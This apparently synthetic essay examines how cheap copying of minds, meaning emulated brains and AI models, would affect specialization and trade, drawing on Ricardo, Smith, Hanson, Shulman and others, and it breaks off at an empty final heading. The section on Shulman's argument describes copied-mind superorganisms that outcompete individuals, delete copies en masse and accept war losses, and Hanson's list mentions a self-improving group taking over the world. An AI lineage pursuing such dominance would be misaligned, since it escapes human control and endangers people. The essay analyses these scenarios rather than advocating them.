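# Cheap copying of minds and the gains from specialization and trade among distinct agents

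## What copying changes, and what trade is for

Economists explain trade by the differences between people and places, and by the years it takes to become good at something. A mind that runs on a computer would weaken both explanations, because its owner could copy it, skills included, for roughly the price of copying a file. Some writers conclude that such a mind would not need trading partners, while others expect the copies to specialize, bargain and trade much as people do. Most of them write about future minds, either simulated human brains or AI systems that can do any job a person can, but current AI models already share some of the relevant properties.

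### One engineer, a thousand copies

Suppose a firm owns a program that does the work of an excellent structural engineer, and makes a thousand copies of it. The firm doesn't need that many engineers, but it has contracts to draft and disputes to settle, which it used to pay an outside law practice to handle. So it trains one copy in law, duplicates that copy a hundred times, and shuts down a hundred of the engineer copies to make room. The debate is, on a small scale, about whether the firm would ever hire the law practice again.

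An *instance* is one running copy of a mind. A *fork* is a copy that goes on to learn separately from its source, and the hundred lawyers all come from one fork. *Retraining* teaches a fork a new skill. The owner pays for it once, and the cost is spread over all later copies. *Merging* would combine what separate forks have learned, here the engineering and the law, into one mind. A *lineage* is everything that descends from one original, so the engineers and the lawyers belong to the same lineage. A lineage can have more than one owner, as this one would if the firm sold fifty of its lawyers to a rival.

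It is easy to underrate how much copying reduces the retraining needed per worker. Suppose a legal education uses as much computing as running one instance for three years. A single lawyer's work would have to justify all of that computing. Split among a hundred copies, it comes to about eleven days of running time each, and among a thousand copies, about one day. Human law students can't share their training this way, since each has to take the whole course.

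In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky considers how copying people would affect scarce talent. He borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that one person walks into and two identical people walk out of. His version can also produce a copy of the person from an earlier date, and it can make any number of copies, each at a noticeable cost. He observes that much of the present economy revolves around a few people who are hard to replace and badly overbooked, with many others employed to save their time. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run the experiments she never has time for. The copies could still specialize, with some training in physics or computer science and collaborating with those who stayed in biology.

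Karnofsky's own interest is in growth. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output once led to more people, until richer families began to have fewer children. The machine would restore this loop by letting output pay for copies of people. In his toy example, a hundred people produce a hundred units a year, every ten units pay for one more duplicate, and productivity starts out rising by 5% a year. The numbers climb slowly at first and then become too large for the spreadsheet to handle. He thinks such an economy could double every year or even every month until it ran short of natural resources, though he acknowledges that this forecast relies on a disputed reading of economic history. The point about talent requires only that copies work as well as the original and cost less than raising and educating another such person. He leaves open who would own or employ all the copies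 of Doudna, and one outcome he mentions is a race between different people to fill the world with copies of themselves.

### Emulated brains and AI models

In the older literature, the copied mind is an *emulation*, or *em*, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson described how it might be done. A neuroscientist would scan one brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its internal state, and join the cell models into a model of the whole brain. If the scan and the models were good enough, the program would respond as that person would. Copying it would then mean copying data, while retraining it would be much like educating a human, perhaps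 at a faster clock speed. Hanson gives the example of training one em well as a lawyer and then making a billion copies.

He also concluded from this that where factories can turn out em hardware quickly, competition should push the wage for any job down to the rent on hardware for one em, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus the cost of getting two productive ems to compete for that type of job. With many copies, the training cost per copy is close to zero, and rent makes up most of the wage. Running ems faster would not change this, because an em running twice as fast would need hardware costing twice as much. The last term presupposes rival suppliers. A lineage that filled all its own posts would still bear the cost of hardware and its share of the training, but it would not need to pay anyone a market wage.

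A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Copying the file costs next to nothing, but running it is expensive because every instance occupies costly processors for as long as it works. An owner with a million stored copies and hardware to run a thousand has a thousand workers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel expects the cost of filling any role with an AI to fall to the cost of the computing it uses. Copying therefore removes the scarcity of trained talent but not of machine time, which is why our firm had to switch off a hundred engineers to run its lawyers.

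Developers routinely fork models by training a copy further on narrower material. A simpler way to get a specialist is to leave the weights unchanged and give an instance the documents and instructions for one job. One commenter on the online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that this already amounts to specialization, however general the underlying model is.

Merging is the least settled of these operations. For emulations it is conjecture. For AI models, developers can train one model on the outputs of several others or average the weights of related forks, but how much of each skill survives has to be tested. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a future firm whose central AI keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learn. Another commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* doubts that this would be simple.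 If every instance rewrites its own weights as it learns on the job, the commenter argues, the forks may stop being compatible, and the owner could then only pick a fork that learned something useful and clone it whole. Cloning a fork that learned law would give the firm more lawyers but would not pass that knowledge to the forks working as engineers.

### Why people specialize and trade

Human beings cannot copy their minds. Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that a machine can be sold, but a skill stays with the person who learned it. Everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate, so training takes up a large part of a working life. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has to study longer or settle for a narrower field, and those with narrower fields have to work with others.

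Jones looked for this pattern in American patent records. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about two thirds of a year per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to change technical field between patents. The age figures cover only the minority of inventors whose birth dates Jones could trace, and they are not a random sample. The evidence for growing teams is stronger, since the growth appears in all 36 of the technical categories he examined. Inventors in fields with a great deal of prior knowledge are more specialized, yet they start at about the same age as everyone else. Jones's explanation is that people will not study much longer for one career than for another that pays the same, so when a field gets deeper they learn a smaller part of it.

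His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did. If someone could have copied Faggin, his time would no longer have been a bottleneck, but Hoff would still have needed one of the copies.

Shortage of time is only one reason to specialize. *Specialization under Uncertainty* (Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, 2004) lists the advantages that Adam Smith saw: repetition makes a worker more adept, changing tasks wastes time, and it is easier to invent a time-saving machine for a single task. The paper adds the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that acquiring a skill is a fixed investment, which returns more the more the skill is used. The resulting split of work among specialists is called the *division of labour*.

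Rosen's argument applies more strongly to copies than to people, because an owner can use the same skill in a thousand instances at once and so can justify training it much further. Smith's point about time wasted in switching tasks applies less strongly to copies, because the owner can change from engineering to law by stopping one instance and starting another.

*Gains from trade* are what the parties to an exchange obtain beyond what each could have produced alone. Even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade because of *comparative advantage*, which belongs to whichever producer gives up the least of other goods to make a given good. In *Comparative Advantage*, Boudreaux gives the example of Ann and Bob, who live on an island with fish and bananas. Ann is better than Bob at getting both, but her lead is much larger in fishing, so she gives up a big catch when she spends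 time picking bananas, while Bob gives up a small one. If Ann fishes, Bob picks bananas and they swap, both can eat more. This works because they give up different amounts of fish for each banana. Two fresh copies of Ann would give up the same amount, so on this reasoning alone they would have nothing to offer each other.

In his Econlib entry on the division of labour, Michael Munger argues that this reasoning is incomplete. He writes that even perfect clones would come to trade, because specializing creates a cost advantage where there was none before. He takes the idea from Smith, who thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ mainly through habit and education. On this view, people trade because they have become different, whether or not they began that way.

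Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh reach a similar result in a formal model. Their workers start identical and choose how to divide their training between two trades before they know which will prosper. Some workers always specialize completely, but if the trades' fortunes vary enough, others learn both as insurance. A planner who could move income from lucky workers to unlucky ones would get more specialization than the market does, because specialists would no longer have to fear a bad year in their own trade. The model is simple and contains no copyable workers. Still, someone who owned a thousand copies and pooled their earnings would be in much the same position as the planner, which suggests that copying under one owner could increase specialization.

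### Specialists without trade

Munger's clones trade because each owns what it makes and wants what the others make. If they all had one owner, the trade could disappear while the specialization stayed. Smith's most famous example, the pin factory, already works this way. He describes pin-making as eighteen separate operations, but the man who draws out the wire does not sell it to the man who cuts it, because the factory's owner owns the pin from beginning to end and directs them both.

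The firm with the thousand copies could run on the same plan, with engineers, lawyers and accountants of a single lineage, each highly trained and poor at the others' work. It might divide labour more finely than any firm today, yet it would buy no skilled work from minds outside that lineage. Conversely, two owners whose minds are all generalists might trade every day because one has cheap electricity and the other has a mine.

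Cheap copying of skills raises two separate questions: whether work stays specialized, and whether the specialists belong to separate lineages and owners who must trade. An experiment in which a team of specialized copies outperforms a single generalist is evidence about specialization but not about ownership. If one company came to own every useful mind, its copies might still divide the work among themselves.

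*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* rejects both specialization and trade, arguing that markets are a workaround for minds that cannot combine and that one universal model will absorb every skill. It replies to Seb Krier, a writer on AI policy, who holds that innovation comes mostly from cooperation and competition among many parties. Krier also holds that no single model will do everything, because running a model costs money and a model can take only a limited amount of material into account at once.

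Hanson expects an economy of ems in which the copies of one person form a *clan*, trusting one another more than outsiders and negotiating on their members' behalf. Carl Shulman has argued that such copies could form a *superorganism*, a group whose members are each ready to be sacrificed for its shared aims. Wei Dai argues that AIs with the same goals would avoid much of the coordination costs that keep human organizations small. *What fully automated firms will look like* still includes specialists, but raises the question of why a firm that can copy any worker would pay another firm's markup. Patel doubts that a single giant firm is inevitable, however, and is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

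Beren Millidge takes a middle position in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026). Better communication makes it easier to deal with outsiders, but it also makes it easier to run a large organization, which is why firms have grown as communication improved instead of breaking up into contractors. He expects individual minds to become narrower and more dependent while the whole they belong to becomes more unified and self-sufficient. He compares such a mind to a liver cell, which has given up nearly everything it would need to live alone but is part of an animal that survives quite well.

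## Trade theory when workers can be copied

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting a weaker mind to find work alongside a stronger one. In Boudreaux's island example, this argument depends on Ann having a limited number of days. If Bob could run a copy of Ann to work in his place, the argument would no longer hold, although Bob might still do quite well.

### Two minds and two hundred units of compute

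Suppose two owners each have 100 units of compute, where a unit is a fixed amount of hardware running for a fixed time. One owns mind A, which can turn a unit into 6 pieces of code or 4 pieces of legal work. The other owns mind B, which can turn a unit into 3 pieces of either. Both owners want equal amounts of code and legal work and have no use for a surplus of either.

If the owners don't deal with each other, A spends 40 units on code and 60 on law, and produces 240 of each. B splits its units evenly and produces 150 of each. Together they make 390 of each good.

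A is better at both jobs, but it gives up one and a half pieces of code for each piece of legal work it does. B gives up only one, so B has the comparative advantage in law. If B uses all its units for law, it makes 300 pieces. A can then use 70 units for code and 30 for law, and the total rises to 420 of each good. The extra 30 of each are the gains from trade. If the owners split them evenly, A's owner ends up with 255 of each good and B's owner with 165, having sold 135 pieces of legal work for 165 pieces of code.

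Now suppose that B's hardware can run a copy of A. If A runs on all 200 units, with 80 used for code and 120 for law, the total output is 480 of each good. A unit of compute produces 4 pieces of legal work when it runs A and 3 when it runs B, so nobody with a free choice would run B, even though B still gives up less code than A for each piece of legal work.

Comparative advantage therefore keeps B in work only while each mind's time is fixed. Once any unit of hardware can run any mind, each task goes to whichever mind does the most of it per unit of compute, so B has work only if it is the best at some task by that measure. A shortage of compute makes matters worse for B, even though A can't do everything, because running the weaker mind then wastes compute that has become more valuable.

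B's owner is in a much better position. Running A on B's old hardware produces 240 of each good, whereas trading B's work brought in 165, so B's owner gains from licensing A at any fee below 75 of each. A's owner had 255 of each under the old arrangement and now makes 240 alone, so any fee above 15 of each is an improvement. Alternatively, B's owner could rent out the hardware for between 165 and 225 of each. The owners can still trade after the minds stop trading, and they have more to gain from it than before.

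If B is an emulated person who owns the hardware she runs on, she is also the one who receives the rent from it. If she owns no other machine, she would have to switch herself off to collect the full rent.

A human worker is like a B whose hardware cannot run A, because nobody can load another mind into a human brain. B's 100 units therefore have no better use, and the owners again end up with 420. However many copies of A there are, each piece of B's legal work can still sell for as much as one and a half pieces of code, because A would have to give up that much code to do the same work. At that price B would earn 180 of each good. But B also needs food and space, and if the land or energy that keeps B alive could run A instead, the same comparison has to be made for land or energy instead of compute.

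### What Ricardo assumed

The standard example of comparative advantage comes from Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In it, a certain quantity of cloth takes the work of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while a certain quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men for both, yet it gains by concentrating on wine and buying English cloth. If each country wants one lot of each good, specializing saves the two countries a total of 30 men's work for a year.

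Ricardo added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and both the wine and the cloth were made there. On his figures, this would save the work of 50 men. He thought it did not happen because owners feel their capital is unsafe outside their control, and because people dislike leaving the country of their birth for a strange government and new laws. He said he would be sorry to see these feelings weakened. Within one country, where capital and labour move freely, he did not expect comparative advantage to govern who made what.

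Copyable minds are closer to the case of a single country. A is in Portugal's position, and a copy of A can start work on B's hardware without A having to emigrate. One of Ricardo's obstacles could remain, though. A's owner may not want to put the weights on a machine that B's owner controls, since B's owner could keep them. If the two owners could not find an arrangement they both trusted, B would work on its own hardware again and output would fall back to 420.

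### When the weaker mind is better at something

Suppose B improves at law and now makes 5 pieces per unit, but still makes only 3 pieces of code. If the owners pool their 200 units, about 91 should run A on code and about 109 should run B on law, which yields roughly 545 of each good. Running A on all 200 units would yield 480 of each. B's legal skill is therefore worth up to 65 of each good per period, and its owner can charge for it.

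This lasts until A's owner retrains a copy of A to do 5 pieces of legal work per unit. The original and retrained copies of A then make 545 of each good without B.

| Arrangement | Output of each good |
|---|---|
| A and B work only for their own owners | 390 |
| A and B keep 100 units each and trade | 420 |
| A runs on all 200 units | 480 |
| A writes code and the improved B does law, on 200 shared units | 545 |
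| A writes code and a retrained fork of A does law, on 200 shared units | 545 |

Ricardo considered much the same event, in which England discovered a new process for making wine. He wrote that England would stop importing wine even though nothing had changed in Portugal. He added that a very large improvement might lead the two countries to swap products, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. B could not swap products with A in this example, because it makes half as much code per unit as A does.

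### When to retrain and when to buy

Whether A's owner would bother to retrain a fork depends on how much legal work there is to do. Let F be the cost of retraining, Q the number of tasks the fork will do before its skill goes out of date, c the cost of running it for one task, and p the price an outsider charges per task. Retraining pays when

F/Q + c < p.

Suppose retraining costs $50 million and brings the cost of running each task to $1.00, while the outsider charges $1.20 per task. The owner saves 20 cents per task, so it takes 250 million tasks to recover the $50 million. With a billion tasks, the full cost is $1.05 per task, and retraining is the better choice. With 50 million tasks, the full cost rises to $2.00 per task, so the owner should keep buying. If the retrained fork needed $1.25 of computing per task, retraining would lose money no matter how many tasks there were.

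But the outsider's price would probably not stay at $1.20. A buyer with a billion tasks can threaten to do them itself for $1.05 each, so the outsider has to charge less than that to keep the business. If the outsider has already paid for its training and its running cost is $1.00 per task, it can charge $1.01 and still gain a little from each sale. The buyer may then never make the fork, but the option to make one has removed most of the outsider's profit, even though the number of tasks traded stays about the same.

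Small niches therefore tend to stay with outsiders, but an outsider that also had to spend $50 million to learn the job would have the same cost per task at the same volume. The outsider has an advantage if it learned the skill long ago, can learn it more cheaply, or serves many buyers. Suppose twenty firms each need 100 million tasks. Each would pay $1.50 per task to do the work with its own fork, while a supplier to all twenty could break even at $1.025. A's owner could become that supplier if the other nineteen firms were willing to send their legal work to a rival.

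If retraining costs $5 million instead of $50 million, the break-even falls to 25 million tasks. The break-even is harder to reach for a skill that needs refreshing every year, because only that year's tasks count towards Q. Hanson's forecasts about ems depend on a similar quantity, the scale at which it is efficient to train a worker for a job. The rule leaves out the costs of bargaining with an outsider and of directing one's own forks. The economist Ronald Coase used costs of these kinds to explain why firms exist.

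### Why identical workers specialize

So far A and B have differed from the start, but copies of A start out the same. Why would they divide up the work? In the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* titled *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith (1776) attributed the difference between a philosopher and a street porter to exchange. Without exchange, he thought, each would have had to provide everything for himself, so both would have done the same work and no great difference could have appeared between them.

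Adam Smith contrasted people with dogs. A mastiff differs by nature from a greyhound more than a philosopher does from a porter, he argued, but the mastiff gets no benefit from the greyhound's speed because dogs cannot trade. A huntsman who owned both dogs could still benefit from their differences without any trade between them, and the owner of a lineage of copied minds is in the same position.

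Smith explains how identical workers become different but says less about how much they gain by it. Becker and Murphy (1994) model this gain in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. Their workers are identical at birth, and making the product requires many tasks. Each worker divides their time between learning the tasks and doing them. If n workers split the tasks equally, output per worker is proportional to n^θ, where θ measures how strongly time spent learning raises skill. With θ at one half, each member of a team of four produces twice as much as someone working alone, because a worker with a quarter of the tasks can spend four times as long learning each one.

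The costs of coordinating specialists limit the size of a team. Becker and Murphy list shirking, misunderstandings, and specialists who hold out for a larger share because the others can't finish without them. The best team size is the one at which another member would add as much to these costs as to output. They use coordination costs to explain why most paediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease. If they did, parents, who often don't know what is wrong with their child, would have to visit several of them.

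*Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen 1983) argues that learning a second skill adds to a worker's training costs but not to the working time they can sell. Mukoyama and Şahin (2005), in *Specialization and Human Capital in Search Equilibrium*, restate this with two tasks that pay the same wage. Suppose a career in either task pays 30, learning one costs 10 and learning both costs 18. A specialist ends up with 20 and a generalist with 12. The second skill costs 8 and adds no earnings, because the generalist can use it only in hours when the first skill would have earned the same wage.

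Uncertainty can reverse this. In Mukoyama and Şahin's second version, one task turns out to be worthless, and workers have to train before they know which. A specialist now has an even chance of earning 30 or nothing, which averages 5 once the cost of training is subtracted. The generalist can switch to the task that pays and still gets 12.

### The same models with copying

In the two-task example, a lineage that trains one mind and makes a thousand copies pays 0.010 per copy for one skill and 0.018 for both. If a thousand new workers do not push down the wage, a specialist copy earns 29.990 after training costs and a generalist copy earns 29.982, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 0.008.

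Uncertainty about demand no longer matters much either. An owner can train two specialist forks, store both files and start whichever is in demand. Training both costs 20, or 0.020 per copy, compared with 0.018 for a generalist. The owner can therefore choose either design and get the same flexibility at almost the same price.

Free copying would remove the gain from specialization in Becker and Murphy's model. That gain arises because several people would otherwise have to learn the same thing. In a lineage, one fork can learn all the tasks and then be copied, or four forks can learn a quarter each, and the lineage learns each task only once either way. For the same total hours of work, the copies produce the same amount. Becker and Murphy note that when output per worker doesn't depend on team size and coordination costs rise with it, the best team has one member. Free copying would produce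 that situation, and the copies would all be generalists.

They also give the example of economists who work on legal questions, many of whom take a law degree so that they don't have to coordinate with lawyers. Far fewer health economists take a medical degree, because it costs so much more. But if a worker with a medical degree could be copied enough times, even that degree would cost very little per copy.

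Within a lineage, Rosen's argument is still a reason to train thoroughly, but it is no longer a reason for each instance to have only a narrow set of skills. Forks have to specialize only if skills compete for capacity within one mind, or if having more skills makes the mind more expensive to run.

Either effect could matter more than the cost of training even if it were small. If a generalist copy produced 1% less than a specialist with the same amount of computing, it would lose 0.3 of its earnings of 30, many times the difference of 0.008. In the earlier example, A's lineage made 545 of each good with one fork for code and another for law. If a single mind held both skills but was 5% worse at each, the total would fall to about 518 of each good, and the lineage's owner would be better off keeping the forks separate. Experiments are needed to determine how much the skills of AI models interfere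 with one another.

Training one mind in ten professions, one after another, also takes ten times as long as training ten forks at the same time in one profession each, unless someone can merge the forks afterwards. An owner in a hurry might therefore use specialists for the first few years and replace them with a generalist later. These specialists would still be forks of A working for A's owner, so using them would not bring back any work for B.

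### A dozen von Neumanns and a chemical factory

In one online discussion, a participant imagined a civilization with billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Another objected that this ignored the cost of running and retraining the copies. The objector argued that people achieve more in groups because they specialize, and that a group of identical von Neumanns would not be very useful until its members had learned different things.

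The first participant agreed that they would have to learn. SQL, the database language, did not exist in von Neumann's lifetime, but he would presumably have picked it up quickly. If he wanted to build a chemical factory, he could make a dozen copies of himself and have one study chemical engineering, another accounting and another industrial automation. After a few months they could plan the factory together. The participant suspected that one von Neumann who had studied all these subjects in turn would do better than the team, but was not sure and thought it mattered little, since people would use whichever arrangement worked.

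By the end the two nearly agreed. The objector still argued that retraining costs money and takes time, so the effects on society would not be instant. The other participant had been assuming a couple of years, and said that only a delay of centuries would be a reason to reconsider. This seems right for the firm planning a factory, since a few months of study matter little if the resulting accountant can be copied indefinitely. The objector also expected a mixture of specialists to be worth more than a group of polymaths, but the two did not settle that question.

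The discussion mentioned trade only in passing, when the participant who proposed the dozen copies remarked that nobody would need to send one away to learn accounting, because a copy that already knew it would be on sale. That seems likely for any common skill, and it extends the make-or-buy rule, since an owner can buy the trained mind as well as the outsider's work one task at a time. If the file costs less than retraining, A's owner will not retrain, and B's owner will sell a licence instead of legal work. Only one lineage has to pay for the training, and another may do most of the work afterwards.

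### What copying leaves to trade

In the dialogue *The Point of Trade*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, removes the reasons for trade one at a time. He first supposes that everyone has the same tastes. People would still trade, he argues, because most of the wealth modern societies have over hunter-gatherers comes from producing more, and very little comes from giving apples to those who like them best. He then lets people switch tasks without losing time, travel instantly, and share the same genes and therefore, by a deliberately silly assumption, the same talents. They still trade, because practice makes each of them better at a particular job. Finally, he lets them download one another's expertise for free, as in the film *The Matrix*, and both speakers agree that there is no reason left to trade.

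A lineage of copies comes close to meeting these conditions, because its members begin with the same tastes and talents. The largest difference is that the download in the film adds a skill to a mind that keeps everything it already knew, whereas copying replaces an engineer with a lawyer. This hardly matters to the owner, but it matters a good deal to an engineer copy that has its own income and a dispute with its landlord, because it would have to hire one of the lawyers.

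Yudkowsky added a note saying that he had spoken too soon and that people would need two more magical powers to have a modern standard of living without trade. He left readers to work out what the powers were, and they proposed far more than two in the comments on *The Point of Trade* on the forum LessWrong.

Several of their suggestions concern physical things. A person with every skill still needs a mine, a truck and a smelter to get iron, and it is wasteful to build a whole set for one person's iron. A large factory making a million shirts spends much less on each shirt than anyone making ten. Copying a mind does not copy the mine or the factory, so whoever owns them has something to sell, as B's owner did with the hardware. Land is the clearest case, because an owner with a million excellent geologists still has to deal with whoever holds the land above the ore.

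Other readers pointed out that people who can share expertise for free may choose not to. If Alice has become very good at picking oranges, she might want some fruit in return for letting others download her skill. One reader observed that a large computer game takes centuries of work to produce and almost none to copy, so in a world without trade every such game would have to be made again for each player. B's owner can likewise refuse to hand over trained weights or data. If the best way to learn a branch of law is to study case files that belong to B's owner, A's owner has to buy the files or accept a higher retraining cost. The law can also prevent substitution. If a government allows only licensed practitioners to do certain work, a fork of A might be able to do it and still have to go through someone with a licence.

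Tastes are harder to remove as a reason for trade than the dialogue assumed. Two people with identical preferences will still trade if one has a hundred apples and the other a hundred oranges, because both prefer their first orange to their ninety-ninth apple. One reader noted that identical people would also have reason to trade unless they had the same good and bad harvests. Separate owners of identical copies would often differ in both holdings and luck, since one might have spare hardware in a month when the other was short of it. Owners with different tastes, such as one who wants a fast return and another who wants to save, would have more to exchange. Yudkowsky may be right that this sort of trade adds less to total output than specialization does, but it does not require the minds to differ.

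The remaining work is too rare to repay retraining. Suppose a small country has an unusual inheritance law, and A's owner expects to need 2 million pieces of work on it before the law changes. If retraining cost $50 million, it would add $25 to the cost of each piece, so a local practice that already knows the law could charge almost $26 before losing the business to a fork. If retraining cost only $500,000, the practice could charge at most about $1.25.

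## Forecasts of an emulation economy: one superorganism or many clans

The local practice keeps its inheritance work because nobody else finds the subject worth learning. Robin Hanson thinks forecasters often overlook this kind of mutual dependence. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), he argued that people who expect dramatic new technologies tend to imagine them in units that need very little from the rest of the world.

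He discusses six such visions, including space colonies, refrigerator-sized factories that can make anything, and a small group whose technology keeps improving itself until the group can take over the world. Small tribes once provided for themselves, he writes, but towns came to specialize within regions, and regions now specialize within a world economy. Transporting goods is expensive, but the benefits of specialization far outweigh the expense and have made the modern world rich. He suspects futurists neglect this because human minds evolved in tribes.

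He applies the argument to the household factory, a box that could make anything. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and the physical equipment for it about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only the equipment. The box would also have to automate the whole manufacturing process, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors.

In the essay, Hanson doesn't consider what would happen to trade if workers could be copied. He had written about copied minds in 1994, but here he mentions them only as a possible route to software with common sense. He observes that knowledge in small pieces of software is cheap to copy but hard to adapt to new circumstances, while knowledge in people is adaptable but expensive to use. An em would be both adaptable and cheap to copy. The history he relies on includes no such workers, so we can't infer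 from it how much trade they would need.

His targets are also small: a colony, a box, a research group. A lineage with a trillion members could be larger than today's world economy and could divide labour just as finely, without buying skilled work from outside. The essay therefore supports continued specialization better than it supports continued trade between lineages. It also predicts that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a person. General-purpose language models have made that forecast look wrong, although the companies that make them still buy chips and electricity from others.

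### How a superorganism would win

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers copied workers and argues that competition would favour superorganisms over ems who look after themselves. His argument starts from the fact that people get tired.

Suppose an em accountant works best at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her owner saves her state at that moment. For each short job, the owner starts a copy from the saved state and deletes it when the job is done, so every client gets the accountant at her best. For a longer job, one copy first reads the client's files. The owner then saves that copy and starts others from it, each to do a short part of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived ems. Ems who cared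 mainly about their own survival would prefer to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion.

Working at peak productivity yields a one-time gain. Shulman expects more from training experiments, because their results accumulate. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one em by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would damage the mind, but deleting the failures would free hardware for further attempts. Some successful methods would work on any em, and others only on the em used in the experiments. The more methods work only on that em, the further its lineage can pull ahead of outsiders.

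Copies of a saved state all start with the same motives, so an owner can justify a lot of effort to learn them. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. A copy might still want different things after a year of its own experiences. Members of a superorganism would therefore consent to deletion after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the tested state would replace them. He argues that any number of copies could cooperate in this way, even if no law required it.

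Such loyalty would also help a lineage recover the cost of its experiments. If each improved em made as many copies as it could, wages would soon fall to the cost of hardware, and the lineage would keep little of the value it had created. Patents and copyrights might help, but labour would be such a large share of business costs that the temptation to pirate ems would be greater than any the software industry has faced. Members who shared the lineage's aims would limit their own numbers without being forced to by a court.

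The last step in the argument is that more productive superorganisms can outbid ordinary ems for hardware. Suppose competition has brought wages down to the rent on hardware, so that ordinary ems earn $100 a day and pay $100 a day in rent. A superorganism whose members produce $105 of work a day on the same machine can offer $103 for it, which an ordinary em living on her wages can't match. Shulman concludes that even a modest lead in productivity could make superorganisms the majority of the em population.

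Governments might forbid superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that such bans would last. If an economy can double in a few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon outgrow its neighbours. It might also be more willing to go to war. He imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but brings retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's own population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace.

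The argument so far leads to a world with more than one superorganism. Shulman adds that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties by contributing copies to joint inspection teams. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from taking home what they learned about the other side's defences. Enough such treaties could create one global authority, but its members would still be distinct lineages and could go on trading with one another.

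The argument about rent must also be made separately for each occupation. If the superorganism's members produce $105 a day as accountants but only $95 as lawyers, they will take over accounting, but ordinary legal ems will outbid them for the machines that run legal work. The superorganism could repeat its experiments in law until it led there too, unless another lineage was doing the same.

### Hanson's reply

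Hanson responded in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that if copies of an em adapt to different tasks, they may be hard to merge into one mind that has everything they learned. A superorganism that makes all its workers from one central em would have to choose a single copy, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task. Suppose one copy scores 10 at engineering and 2 at law, another scores 2 at engineering and 10 at law, and a third scores 7 at both. The third has the best average, but it would lose both jobs to the others.

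This counts against a lineage with only one template, but Shulman's argument doesn't require a single template. An owner could store a tested engineer and a tested lawyer, both descended from the same human, and keep restarting each from its own saved state. The owner would have to test both for loyalty, and again whenever either learned something new. That would be a real expense, but the owner could have specialists without hiring an outsider. Hanson's objection is a good reason to expect specialization, but it doesn't show that the specialists would come from different lineages.

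He also expects constant deletion to reduce innovation. If a legal copy notices a better way to draft a contract near the end of its hour, the idea is lost unless the copy writes it down. Shulman's owner would still discover things through training experiments, and could save a new state after a copy learned something important. But somebody has to think of a question before designing an experiment to answer it, and people learn a good deal at work without planning to. This objection seems stronger for new or changing jobs than for routine ones.

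Hanson argues that genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing their minds further toward intense loyalty would probably weaken them in other ways, perhaps by reducing their mental agility. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how large the loss would be, and an owner who could experiment on a million copies would be well placed to look for ways to avoid it.

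Hanson's most important objection is that ems could get most of the same gains cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have always faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, and none of this required shared values. Unlike farmers, ems could also agree to the terms of their lives before those lives began. An em might accept a sum of money at the start and agree to end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and Hanson thinks it would cost little more to apply the same rules among copies of one person.

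This seems persuasive for short jobs. An em who has agreed to work for an hour might change her mind after fifty-nine minutes, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement. But Hanson expects that ems who accept such deals peacefully would be much easier to find than ems devoted to a superorganism. Contracts are less reassuring about trade secrets. A clan can forbid its members to make extra copies, but a court can't act against an illegal copy on a private machine until it learns of it.

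Hanson also doubts that shared values can extend very far. He says that both species and human organizations are more united on a small scale than on a large one, as a firm is more united than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and the differences may be hard to detect and remove. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organizations of ems would be somewhat larger than ours.

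In a note added to the post, Hanson says he expects an em labour market to have a "natural efficient scale of training", at which all the workers who do some range of tasks are copies of the same intensely trained em. He concedes that these workers would find it easier to share values and so would coordinate a bit better, but he sees no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

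If the range is tax law, then every tax lawyer might be a copy of the same person. The width of the range would depend on the cost of training and the amount of work, as does a firm's choice between retraining a fork and buying from outside. The concession allows one original to supply several ranges, with a separately trained fork for each. The number of lineages then depends on how much the originals differ in what they can learn to do well. Two clans can each sell what the other lacks if the best tax lawyer comes from one human and the best surgeon from another, but a single clan can supply both if the same human is the best starting point for each.

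### If merging becomes cheap

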